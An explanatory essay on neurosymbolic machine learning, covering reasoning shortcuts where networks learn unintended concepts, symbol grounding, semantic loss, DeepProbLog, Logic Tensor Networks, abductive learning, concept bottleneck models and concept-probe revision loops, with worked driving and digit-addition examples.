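# Using structured knowledge to make neural networks learn the concepts their operators intend

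## How a network's concepts can differ from its operators' concepts

A neural network's operator is the person or organisation that trains it and whose intentions it should serve. The operator supplies example inputs with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers match. In the simplest case, the procedure compares only the answers, so the network's steps for reaching them can differ from the ones the operator had in mind. One proposed remedy is to impose structured knowledge on the network, in the form of named concepts and explicit rules about how they relate. Researchers disagree about how to do this, and some doubt that it's needed.

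A self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian on the road or a red light ahead. If its operator trains its network on dashcam images labeled only "stop" or "go", the network can treat pedestrians as a kind of red light and never make a mistake in training, since both call for the same action. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* to show that the confusion can persist even when the training set includes every combination of lights and pedestrians. More images of the same kind don't help, because a network that mixes up the two still gives the right answer on all of them.

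### What a learned concept is

A concept here is a property or relation, such as "pedestrian present", that a system represents and uses to make decisions. No part of an ordinary network is labeled "pedestrian present". The network turns an image into long lists of numbers, layer after layer. If it has a concept of pedestrians, that concept is some pattern in those numbers that researchers have to search for.

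Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on planetary orbits, and it predicted trajectories accurately even for solar systems that weren't in its training data. A physicist would derive such predictions from the force of gravity. But when the researchers had the model predict forces and searched for a formula that fitted those predictions, they got a nonsensical law. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), describes the same failure in a network the size of GPT-2 after training on as many as 20 billion tokens (the small units into which the data is split), and treats the cause as an open question. The result shows that the model doesn't extrapolate the way Newton's laws would, but it provides much less information about what the model uses instead.

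*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a researcher can display every internal neuron as a picture. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, the other from stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train networks. The evolved network came close to having one reusable component for each feature of the image. The network trained by gradient descent built the skull from disconnected fragments that interfered with one another, so changing a weight tended to disturb several features at once. The comparison shows that networks with identical outputs can work very differently inside, but this is a position paper about a toy task and provides only weak evidence about large language models.

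### What structured knowledge looks like

Structured knowledge is knowledge in explicit symbolic form. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer et al., 2019) surveys the forms that researchers have built into learning systems, from physical equations to logic. The driving rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop" is a typical piece of logic. A taxonomy sorts concepts into kinds, so anything that counts as a bus also counts as a vehicle. Relations connect things, as in "man wears shirt", which a knowledge graph stores as two nodes with an edge between them. A constraint rules out combinations, such as a traffic light that is red and green at the same time.

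Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote 243 constraints by hand for 22 driving videos in which objects carry labels from a list of 41. Of these constraints, 214 forbid two labels from occurring together. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) phrases one of them as "A motorbike cannot be a bus". Others tie actions to agents, such as the rule that whatever is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, and the constraints rule out all but just under five million. The researchers left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians don't always do so.

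### From image to decision

A neurosymbolic system combines a trained network with explicit knowledge of this kind. In the design that matters most here it has two parts, and Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, go through them for a simplified version of the driving task. The concept extractor is a neural network that takes the image and returns a probability for each named concept: say 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "green light". The inference layer then derives the decision from those numbers and the rule. (Some systems learn this second step as well.) If the concept probabilities are independent, the car may go only when there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, so

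$$P(\text{stop}) = 1 - (1 - 0.9)(1 - 0.2) = 0.92.$$

If the two numbers are swapped, so that the extractor gives 0.2 for "red light" and 0.9 for "pedestrian", the probability of stopping is still 0.92. Training rewards the extractor for a high probability of "stop" on images with that label, so the label doesn't favor either the correct assignment or the swapped one. The confusion is one of several solutions that score equally well, and a given network may or may not learn it.

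The operator could remove the ambiguity in this case by labelling pedestrians and lights in the training images. Most operators of such systems don't, because collecting labels for every concept is expensive.

### The symbol grounding problem

The word "pedestrian" in the rule means something to the operator who wrote it, but inside the system it is the name of a slot, and something has to connect that slot to real people on roads. This connection is the symbol's grounding. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning for the system itself, when their meaning seems "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared this to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes this problem from Searle's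 better-known Chinese Room argument, which targets neural networks as well as symbolic programs; Harnad criticised purely symbolic AI, and he thought the problem had a solution. A neural network would learn to detect horses and stripes from sensory input, and names would attach to what it had learned to detect. "Zebra", defined as "horse" and "stripes", would then inherit its grounding from those two symbols, and someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from the definition.

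The driving system follows much the same plan, but its feedback differs in an important way. Harnad's network learns from images "paired with feedback indicating their names", so the feedback corrects it if it calls a mule a horse. The car's network gets feedback only about stopping and going, which never corrects it for calling a pedestrian a "red light".

### Four things a system can get right

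A system's answers are the easiest thing to check. On inputs like those in training, the car stops when it should. An output is valid if it follows the given rules, whether or not the system's concepts are correct. Accurate systems can still produce invalid outputs. Giunchiglia's team ran six video detectors that had never been given the rules. More than 90% of their predictions broke at least one rule, and one of the more accurate detectors broke more rules than a less accurate one. These models date from 2022, so the percentage is of historical interest. Giunchiglia and colleagues eliminated the violations with a remedy that was simple in principle, an added step that turns any forbidden output into a permitted one.

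A network can satisfy the rules it is trained on without learning the concepts its operators intend. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. A network receives three images of handwritten digits, and its only training signal is the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can label every image a zero and never break the rule, because 0 + 0 = 0, yet it will have learned nothing about digits.

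For concepts to be correct, the extractor's output has to agree with the facts. Marconato and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, write this as

$$p_\theta(C \mid x) = p^*(G \mid x) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

where $C$ stands for the concepts the network has learned, $G$ for the true ones, and $\theta$ for the network's weights. The condition never mentions the answer. That's why a test of answers alone can't establish it.

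The last case is out-of-distribution behaviour, which is behaviour on inputs or tasks that differ from those in training. Suppose the car's extractor outputs "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never outputs "pedestrian". Suppose the operator then reuses it in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for people.

| On the road | Extractor's report | Car's decision | Ambulance's decision in an emergency |
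|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Red light | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |
| Pedestrian and red light | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |

Both vehicles obey their rules to the letter, given what the extractor reports. The ambulance drives at pedestrians anyway.

Correct concepts would have prevented this, but they don't guarantee good behaviour everywhere. An extractor that reliably recognises pedestrians in sunshine may miss them in snow, and the system then makes the wrong decision even though its rule is right and its concept worked in training.

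### Why operators care about the concepts

Wrong concepts are acceptable to an operator who only needs answers that are accurate and follow the rules under training conditions. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 survey, and add that it is hard to tell how often the problem occurs in real applications because the documented cases come mostly from benchmarks. But people usually choose a neurosymbolic system with named concepts because they also want to read its reasoning, reuse its parts in new tasks, and prove properties of it.

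A system's explanations can be plainly wrong. The car that confuses pedestrians with red lights stops for a pedestrian, and the explanation it produces is a red light, although no traffic light is in view. Marra and colleagues point out that such an explanation can be faithful to the symbolic calculation, which did use "red light", while leaving out how the network produced that symbol. An engineer who inspects the calculation will therefore find no mistake in it.

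Reusing the network's concepts fails in the ambulance example, and it can also cause problems more gradually. If the operator later trains the car on a new concept, "stop sign", with a rule that the car must stop at one, stop signs lead to the same action as the red lights and pedestrians that the network already lumps together. Further training may then add stop signs to that group, so that each new task starts from worse concepts than the one before.

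Formal checks worry me less for their difficulty than for what a successful one would mean, or so a cautious operator might put it.

An operator might want to prove that the car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. The checking software's only definition of "pedestrian" is the extractor's output, which never switches on in the confused network. The property therefore holds trivially, because there are no cases to test it. The proof would be formally correct but would give the operator no information about how the car treats people on the road.

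### Where researchers disagree

There are four competing views on what to do about this. The first is that operators should train the network under their rules, because enough constraints will rule out all but the right concepts. The second is that people must name and label the concepts themselves, as they do for concept bottleneck models, networks that must pass each decision through a layer of human-named concepts. The third is that rules belong outside the network, where they can define an agent's goal or serve as a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions that violate a formal specification. The fourth is that large models come to share human concepts through data and scale, without imposed structure. This is close to the "representational optimism" that Kumar and colleagues set out to challenge.

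Five questions divide these views:

1. Does obeying the rules settle what the concepts mean, or can reasoning shortcuts (wrong groundings that still give correct, rule-abiding decisions in training) survive?
2. Once a network has learned the wrong concepts, what corrects them, and at what cost?
3. Do agents built on named concepts pursue the goal their operators intended?
4. Does structured knowledge work with large pretrained models?
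5. Can operators write down the concepts they care about in the first place?

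## The view that rules used in training teach the right concepts

Operators often have knowledge, such as how to add two digits, that they can write down in a minute but that a network would need thousands of examples to learn. Researchers who train networks with rules want to use this knowledge directly. They expect the network to learn better concepts as a result, because the rules leave it fewer ways to go wrong.

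The idea predates deep learning. In the early 1990s Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik built small "knowledge-based" networks out of rules. Each rule became a neuron, and each condition of the rule became a strong connection into that neuron, so the network gave the same answers as the rules before any training. Ordinary training on examples then adjusted the connections, which could correct rules that were only roughly right. One of their test cases was DNA, where biologists had an incomplete theory of which sequences mark the start of a gene. But nothing kept the network consistent with the rules once training began. Most newer methods put the rules into the training signal, or into a layer on top of the network, rather than into the network's structure.

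### The case for rules

Training is a search among the functions that a network could compute, and rules narrow that search further than data alone. The constraints that Giunchiglia's team wrote for road videos allow fewer than one in 400,000 of the possible label combinations. If explicit logic reduces what a network has to learn, a smaller network with less data may be enough. Marra and colleagues list this among the main opportunities for the field, though they call it a research hypothesis.

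Digit addition is the strongest example for this argument. The operator has pairs of images of handwritten digits, with each pair labelled only with its sum. Suppose the concept extractor looks at each image separately and reads every image of the digit $a$ as some digit $f(a)$. A pair of twos has the label 4, so a network that gets every sum right must satisfy $f(2) + f(2) = 4$, which means $f(2) = 2$. The same argument works for the other nine digits. The addition rule therefore fixes all ten concepts without labels for individual digits, provided the training data include a pair of each digit. Other rules are less helpful. For example, wrong groundings can also satisfy the driving rule.

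Rules also hold outside the training data. Addition works the same way for long numbers as for short ones, so an extractor that reads digits correctly shouldn't need retraining when the numbers get longer. If a system applies its rules every time it answers, it also can't give an answer that breaks them.

### The semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turned rules into a penalty. Their starting point is a network that outputs a probability $p_i$ for each of several yes-or-no variables. Imagine flipping a weighted coin for each variable, with those probabilities. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the resulting combination satisfies the rule $\alpha$:

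$$L^s(\alpha, p) = -\ln \sum_{x \models \alpha} \; \prod_{i:\, x_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, x_i = 0} (1 - p_i).$$

The sum runs over every combination $x$ of true and false values that satisfies the rule. The loss is zero if the network assigns all its probability to a permitted combination, and it grows as the network assigns more to forbidden ones.

Take the earlier driving image, with 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", and suppose its label is "stop". Three combinations agree with the label:

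- a red light and no pedestrian, with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$
- a pedestrian and no red light, with probability $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$
- both, with probability $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$

They again add up to 0.92, so the semantic loss is $-\ln 0.92 \approx 0.083$. If the label were "go", only the combination with neither would be consistent with it. That combination has probability 0.08, so the loss would be about 2.53.

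On the "stop" image, a small increase in the red-light probability raises the 0.92 probability of "stop" eight times as much as the same increase in the pedestrian probability (the derivatives are 0.8 and 0.1). Training on "stop" images therefore mostly raises whichever concept's probability is already higher. Training on a "go" image lowers both probabilities, because "go" implies that both concepts are absent, while "stop" implies only that at least one is present.

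In practice the semantic loss is one term in a larger sum. Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, in *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, a 2026 tutorial, give the general form of such methods as

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_k \phi_k(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\phi_k$ measures how badly the outputs violate rule $k$, and $\lambda$ sets how much violations count. The operator has to choose $\lambda$ by trial. Xu and colleagues ended up with 0.005 for image classification and 0.5 for a path-finding task.

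Unlike other penalties, the semantic loss comes with a proof that its formula is essentially unique. Xu and colleagues listed properties that such a penalty should have, for instance that a stricter rule never gives a smaller penalty than a looser one, and showed that only this formula has them all, up to a constant factor. One consequence is that logically equivalent ways of writing a rule give the same penalty.

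### Probabilistic logic layers

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, place the rules after the network. Their system extends ProbLog, a programming language in which a programmer attaches probabilities to facts and the software works out the probability of whatever follows from them. In DeepProbLog a neural network supplies some of those probabilities. Marconato and colleagues write the general form of such a layer as

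$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x} \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \models K\}\; p(c \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $c$ a combination of concept values, $y$ the answer and $K$ the rules. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the concepts and the answer together obey the rules, and 0 otherwise. $Z_x$ makes the probabilities of all answers sum to 1. For the driving image, the layer returns 0.92 for "stop" and 0.08 for "go". With the label "stop", the training loss is $-\ln 0.92$, the same as the semantic loss. Unlike with the semantic loss, the network has no separate output for the action, and the layer must use the rule to make every decision.

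In the longer journal version, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, go through a case of digit addition. The program needs two lines. One declares that a network classifies digit images, and the other defines addition. Given images of a 0 and a 1 and the query "is the sum 1?", the software proceeds in steps:

1. It keeps only the parts of the program that can matter. Digits above 1 drop out, since they can't contribute to a sum of 1.
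2. It runs the network on both images. Suppose the network gives the first image 0.8 for "0" and 0.1 for "1", and the second image 0.2 for "0" and 0.6 for "1".
3. It adds up the ways to reach the sum: $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.50$.
4. In training, it computes how this 0.50 changes with each of the network's outputs, and standard backpropagation carries the correction on into the network's weights.

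The addition rule is written in first-order logic, which allows variables, so one line covers every pair of images. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) contrasts this with the semantic loss, which it describes as confined to propositional logic, where each statement about each object needs its own true-or-false variable.

### Logic Tensor Networks and fuzzy logic

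Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In fuzzy logic of this kind, each logical connective becomes an arithmetic operation. Their preferred set is

$$\neg a = 1 - a, \quad a \wedge b = ab, \quad a \vee b = a + b - ab, \quad a \rightarrow b = 1 - a + ab.$$

A statement about all objects becomes a kind of average over the $n$ objects in the data:

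$$\forall: \quad 1 - \Big(\tfrac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The exponent $p$ controls how strict "all" is. If a rule holds fully for three objects and fails completely for a fourth, its degree of truth is 0.75 with $p = 1$ and 0.5 with $p = 2$, and it approaches 0 as $p$ grows, so the operator can state rules that have exceptions. Training maximises the combined degree of truth of all the rules and the training labels, which are entered as further statements.

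Researchers still use the method. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies it to business records such as loan applications.

For the driving image, fuzzy logic gives $0.9 + 0.2 - 0.18 = 0.92$, the same number as before. But this agreement depends on how the operator writes the rule. "A pedestrian or a red light" is logically equivalent to "a red light, or a pedestrian and no red light". In the second version, the last part gets $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, and the whole rule gets $0.9 + 0.02 - 0.018 = 0.902$. Fuzzy logic subtracts an overlap between the two parts, although they can't both be true. For the same reason, it gives 0.91 for "a red light or no red light", which is always true.

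Badreddine and colleagues give an example with a conditional rule and three objects, one of which doesn't meet the rule's condition. The rule's degree of truth is 0.833 if that object counts as trivially satisfying the rule, and 0.75 if the object is left out. The two readings are equivalent in classical logic.

Such differences can determine whether a network learns anything from a rule. Xu and colleagues tried a fuzzy penalty to compare with their own. It used a different set of operations, in which "or" adds two values and caps the result at 1. They tested two encodings of the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class. One encoding gave the value 1 whatever the network's output, and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1. Neither provided a usable signal, so Xu and colleagues left the results out of their comparison.

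Fuzzy rules can also push a network towards the wrong concept. For example, a network trained with the rule "if it is a bus, it is a vehicle" might give an object 0.6 for "bus" and 0.3 for "vehicle". Under the formula above, the rule's degree of truth rises by 0.6 for each unit that "vehicle" increases and by 0.7 for each unit that "bus" decreases. Training will therefore do slightly more to lower "bus" than to raise "vehicle", even if the object really is a bus. The thesis *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) reports a modified implication that balances the two corrections and outperformed the others tested. Other operations have different problems. When "or" is computed as the maximum, only the larger value gets a correction, and *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) criticises this family of operations as inefficient for that reason.

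Marconato and colleagues note that, for certain problems, the values that best satisfy the rules under fuzzy logic don't correspond to any assignment of true and false that obeys the original rules. But fuzzy logic avoids the sum over all combinations of concepts that makes probabilistic logic require so much computation.

### Abductive learning

Abduction is reasoning from an outcome to a possible cause. In abductive learning, the software works backwards from the correct answer to the concepts that would explain it. Marconato and colleagues describe the training step as follows. The extractor first makes its best guess $\bar{c}$ about the concepts. The reasoner then looks for the nearest combination that would give the right answer $y$ under the rules $K$:

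$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c'} \; d(\bar{c}, c') \quad \text{subject to} \quad (c', y) \models K,$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance, such as the number of concepts that have to change. The extractor then trains on $\hat{c}$ as if a person had supplied those labels, and the cycle starts again.

On the driving image, the extractor's best guess is "red light, no pedestrian". If the label is "stop", this guess already explains it and training reinforces the guess. If the label is "go", the reasoner has to change the guess to "no red light, no pedestrian". The correction is harder to choose when the extractor detects neither and the label is "stop". Adding a red light and adding a pedestrian are then equally small changes, so the distance measure or a tie-breaking rule has to pick one. A probabilistic layer would keep both explanations and weigh them.

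Committing to one explanation means the reasoner never has to produce derivatives, so the operator can use an ordinary logic program or solver with the rules in their exact form. But a wrong early guess can reinforce itself. According to Marconato and colleagues, abductive learning and Logic Tensor Networks both tend to get stuck more easily in local optima.

### Why a penalty encourages compliance and a layer can guarantee it

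The four methods differ in what happens to the rules after training.

| Method | Rules during training | Rules in use | Can an answer break the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | Penalty | Absent | Yes |
| DeepProbLog | Layer | Layer | No |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Fuzzy penalty | Select the best-fitting answer | Sometimes |
| Abductive learning | Correct the extractor's guesses | Derive the answer | No |

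A penalty adds a finite amount to the loss when the network breaks a rule. If breaking the rule reduces the ordinary training loss by more than that amount, training will favour the violation. Even a network that breaks no rules on its training data may break some on new inputs, because the rules are not enforced after training.

Xu and colleagues measured how much a penalty for breaking a rule improves a network's outputs. They trained a small network to find the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid with some edges removed, using 1,600 examples in total. The rule was that the output had to be a connected path between the right endpoints. The penalty raised the share of test outputs that followed this rule from 7% to 70%, and the share of completely correct answers from 6% to 29%. In a second task, the network had to predict how a person would rank four types of sushi from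 the person's ranking of six others. The penalty raised the share of outputs that were valid rankings from 3% to 55%. These are large improvements on tasks that Xu and colleagues chose for their difficulty, but 30% of outputs in the first task and 45% in the second were still invalid.

In the probabilistic layer, by contrast, the indicator in the formula gives every forbidden answer a probability of exactly zero, on new images as well as old ones. The correction step that Giunchiglia's team added to their road detectors gives a similar guarantee, and so do some fuzzy layers. Shields are used for the same reason, since encouraging a system to follow a rule doesn't guarantee that it will.

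The guarantee covers only the link between concepts and answer, so it doesn't help when the extractor misses a pedestrian. A layer also has to run every time the system answers, whereas a network trained with the semantic loss doesn't need the rules after training, so its speed and memory use are the same as normal.

Marconato and colleagues report that a probabilistic layer and the semantic loss have the same effect on the extractor if training reaches the optimum. Both then produce concepts that comply with the rules, but neither is more likely than the other to produce the intended ones.

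### What the experiments found

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a plain convolutional network on digit addition. Both learned from pairs of images labeled only with the sum of their digits. The plain network took both images at once and chose among the 19 possible sums.

| Training pairs | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
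| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The gap widens as data become scarce. Manhaeve and colleagues attribute this to the size of the task, since the plain network has to deal with 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to tell ten digits apart. But the average for 300 pairs comes with a standard deviation of 25 points, so the rule didn't make learning from so few examples reliable.

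They then used the network trained on single digits to add two-digit numbers, with a small change to the program and no further training. It got 93.4% right. Training on 15,000 two-digit examples gave 95.2%, a difference they didn't consider significant. The plain network, trained on the same examples, reached only 60.9%. The rule also helped with bad data. When 60% of the sums in the training set were random numbers, DeepProbLog still scored 92.9% on the original single-digit task, while the plain network scored 52.7%.

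This is good evidence that training with a rule can teach a network concepts that it can apply to new combinations. It is also close to an ideal case, because the addition rule is exactly true and covers the whole step from concepts to answer. The plain network had no such rule and had to learn arithmetic from examples.

Xu and colleagues ran a less artificial test, classifying images with few labels, on three image collections. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they kept 100 labels and hid the rest. The only rule was that each image shows exactly one of the ten digits. The semantic loss applied this rule to the unlabelled images by rewarding the network for settling on a single class. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. On pictures of clothing, also with 100 labels, it rose from 69.5% to 86.7%. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, it rose from 77.1% to 81.8%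 with 4,000 labels, though this result comes from a single run. When all labels were available, the rule made almost no difference on any collection.

These gains are weaker evidence about rules than they appear to be. Xu and colleagues also tried penalizing uncertain predictions in general, without using any logic, and reached 96.3% on MNIST with 100 labels. So about nine-tenths of the improvement came from pushing the network towards confident answers. They reply that nobody has a straightforward way to extend this simpler penalty to complicated rules such as "the output must be a path", where the semantic loss still applies.

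Marra and colleagues added to the evidence on new combinations in 2026. They point to systems that learned to sort short lists and then sorted longer ones, and to networks trained jointly with rules that applied what they learned from short sums to long ones and from a few Tower of Hanoi disks to more. They call these results encouraging but limited to structured settings, and say that the benefit depends on whether the rules still hold in the new situation. Their most practical example is protein design. A designer may need to fix a protein's total charge or the amino acid at a particular position, and purely neural generation struggles to satisfy several such constraints at once.

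### The cost of exact reasoning

A standard objection is that these methods are too slow for large problems. The semantic loss and the probabilistic layer both contain a sum over combinations of concepts, which training would have to compute repeatedly. A set of $k$ yes-or-no concepts has $2^k$ combinations, so the 41 labels in the road videos have 2.2 trillion. Computing this sum is called weighted model counting, and it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. No known method does this quickly in every case.

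The usual answer is to do most of the work once, in advance. Software can compile a rule into a circuit, a diagram of "and" and "or" gates with two special properties. The branches of an "or" can never be true together, and the branches of an "and" never share a variable. "A pedestrian or a red light" becomes "a red light, or no red light and a pedestrian", the same rewriting that misled fuzzy logic. Because of the two properties, "or" can now become addition and "and" multiplication:

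$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92.$$

Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, and a second, backward pass computes the derivatives for training. For the rule that exactly one of $n$ classes applies, this method reduces the number of steps from order $n^2$ to order $n$.

The circuit also stays the same when the network's probabilities change, so the software can reuse it. In the digit task, Manhaeve and colleagues needed only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum. Preparing an example took about 0.01 seconds and evaluating it took 0.002 seconds. In their largest program, a simplified game of poker, preparation took 1.3 seconds and evaluation took 0.05 seconds. These are small problems, though, and for some rules the circuit grows exponentially with the length of the formula, so compilation only moves the difficulty from the sum to the circuit.

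Newer methods give up some exactness or avoid building the whole circuit. Marra and colleagues describe several:

- EXAL samples some of the concept combinations that explain an answer, and learns from those.
- A-NeSI trains a second neural network to imitate the results of the exact calculation, so that later queries are fast.
- Anytime algorithms compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability and tighten both until the time runs out.
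- DPNL searches the combinations one concept at a time and stops as soon as the answer is settled. If there is a red light, for example, it doesn't need to consider pedestrians.
- KLay keeps the calculation exact but rearranges circuits so that graphics processors can evaluate many parts in parallel.

*On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) shows how a guided search can work with DeepProbLog programs. Researchers in protein design replaced the global calculation during training with many local ones and trained on proteins in which several thousand amino acids interact.

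Marra and colleagues conclude from this that "neurosymbolic methods can't scale" is a misconception, though they accept that exact reasoning remains hard in the worst case and that approximations can sacrifice accuracy or guarantees. How much these limits matter depends on what the operator uses the rules for. A rough signal is often enough for training, because many small corrections average out. Certifying that a deployed system meets its specification requires firmer bounds and may take substantially more computation than the training did.

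## The view that the concepts themselves must be named and labelled

Rules like the driving rule can't separate pedestrians from red lights, so some researchers want people to label the concepts as well as the answers. They also want a person to be able to read the concepts while the system is in use and correct any that are wrong.

The operator has to pay for the labels and also, as Marra and colleagues point out, choose a suitable vocabulary of concepts. Pretrained models can now produce some of the labels, but this introduces other problems.

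### The concept bottleneck model

A radiologist who grades arthritis in a knee looks for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that have to grade X-rays using the same kind of signs. The prediction is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the concept extractor and $f$ is the inference layer, so the image $x$ affects the answer only through $g(x)$. The inference layer is learned, so the operator doesn't need to know the rule for turning signs into a grade.

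Almost any network can be converted. The engineer resizes one of its layers to have one neuron per concept and adds a penalty for concept values that differ from the labels. There are three ways to train the result, given images $x_i$ with concept labels $c_i$ and answers $y_i$:

- Independent training fits the two parts separately. The extractor minimises $\sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i)$, and the inference layer learns from the true concepts by minimising $\sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$.
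- Sequential training fits the extractor in the same way and then freezes it. The inference layer learns from the extractor's output, mistakes included, by minimising $\sum_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)$.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising $\sum_i [L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda L_C(g(x_i), c_i)]$.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count. When $\lambda$ is near zero, joint training produces an ordinary network whose middle layer has concept names but is barely trained to match the concept labels.

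Koh and colleagues tested all three on 36,369 knee X-rays, each labelled with ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The networks are long out of date, so only the differences between the rows matter.

| Training | Knee X-rays (root-mean-square error in grade) | Birds (wrong species) |
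|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On the birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy, though joint training recovered more than half of the drop.

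The labels also made the concepts easier to read. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong. Linear classifiers trained to read the same attributes from inside the standard network got 9% wrong.

Koh and colleagues also trained the models on images with each bird species pasted onto its own type of background, then tested them with the backgrounds shuffled. The standard network's error rose to 62.7%, while the bottleneck models' error stayed between 48% and 50%. Many species share an attribute like "black wings", so it appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the extractor was less likely to rely on any of them. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help similarly.

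### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose the extractor reports a bone spur that the radiologist recognises as an artefact of the image. She can set that value to "absent", and the inference layer computes a new grade. She can also do this to see what the grade would have been without the spur. She can't do either with an ordinary network, because it has no value for the spur that she can change.

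Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the extractor's values with the true labels. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results once all ten concepts were correct, because its inference layer had learned from true concepts. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other two training methods.

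Corrections helped with the birds too, but those results are optimistic. The researchers had set the attribute labels by majority vote within each species, so every crow is labelled as having black wings if most crows are. Each correction therefore describes the species rather than the individual bird, which reveals part of the answer. The simulated expert also never made a mistake.

In a joint model for X-rays with $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing the model's concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error. That shouldn't happen if the values represent the concepts they are named after.

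### Finding concepts in a trained network

A bottleneck requires concept labels throughout training. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues proposed a cheaper method for networks that already exist, the concept activation vector. To find "stripes", the operator collects some pictures with stripes and some without, runs them all through the network, and records the activity $h(x)$ of one layer. A linear classifier, or probe, then learns to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction in which the probe's "stripes" score rises fastest. If $s(h)$ is the network's score for "zebra", then

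$$\nabla s(h(x)) \cdot v$$

measures how much that score changes when the layer's activity moves slightly towards "stripes". A positive value for most zebra pictures suggests that stripes count in favour of "zebra".

This gives the operator a diagnosis but no way to act on it. Wagner and d’Avila Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, turn it into a loop for revising the network. They keep the probe but use its output as the degree of truth of a logical statement, "$x$ has stripes", which Logic Tensor Networks can combine with other statements. The loop has four steps:

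1. The operator trains a network, with or without rules.
2. The operator writes a query in logic, and the software computes how true it is across the data.
3. If the operator rejects what the query reveals, they write down the rule that should hold instead.
4. Training resumes from the saved weights, with the new rule added, and the operator queries the network again.

The worked example in *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* uses GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The researchers trained probes for concepts including "stripes" and "horse family", using 150 pictures and 150 counterexamples for each. The query "anything in the horse family with stripes is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 images. They then gave the network a picture of a quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with a brown striped coat, which it classified as a zebra.

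An operator who disagrees can add a probe for "black and white" and a new rule:

$$\forall x: \; \text{equid}(x) \wedge \text{stripe}(x) \wedge \neg\text{bw}(x) \rightarrow \neg\text{zebra}(x).$$

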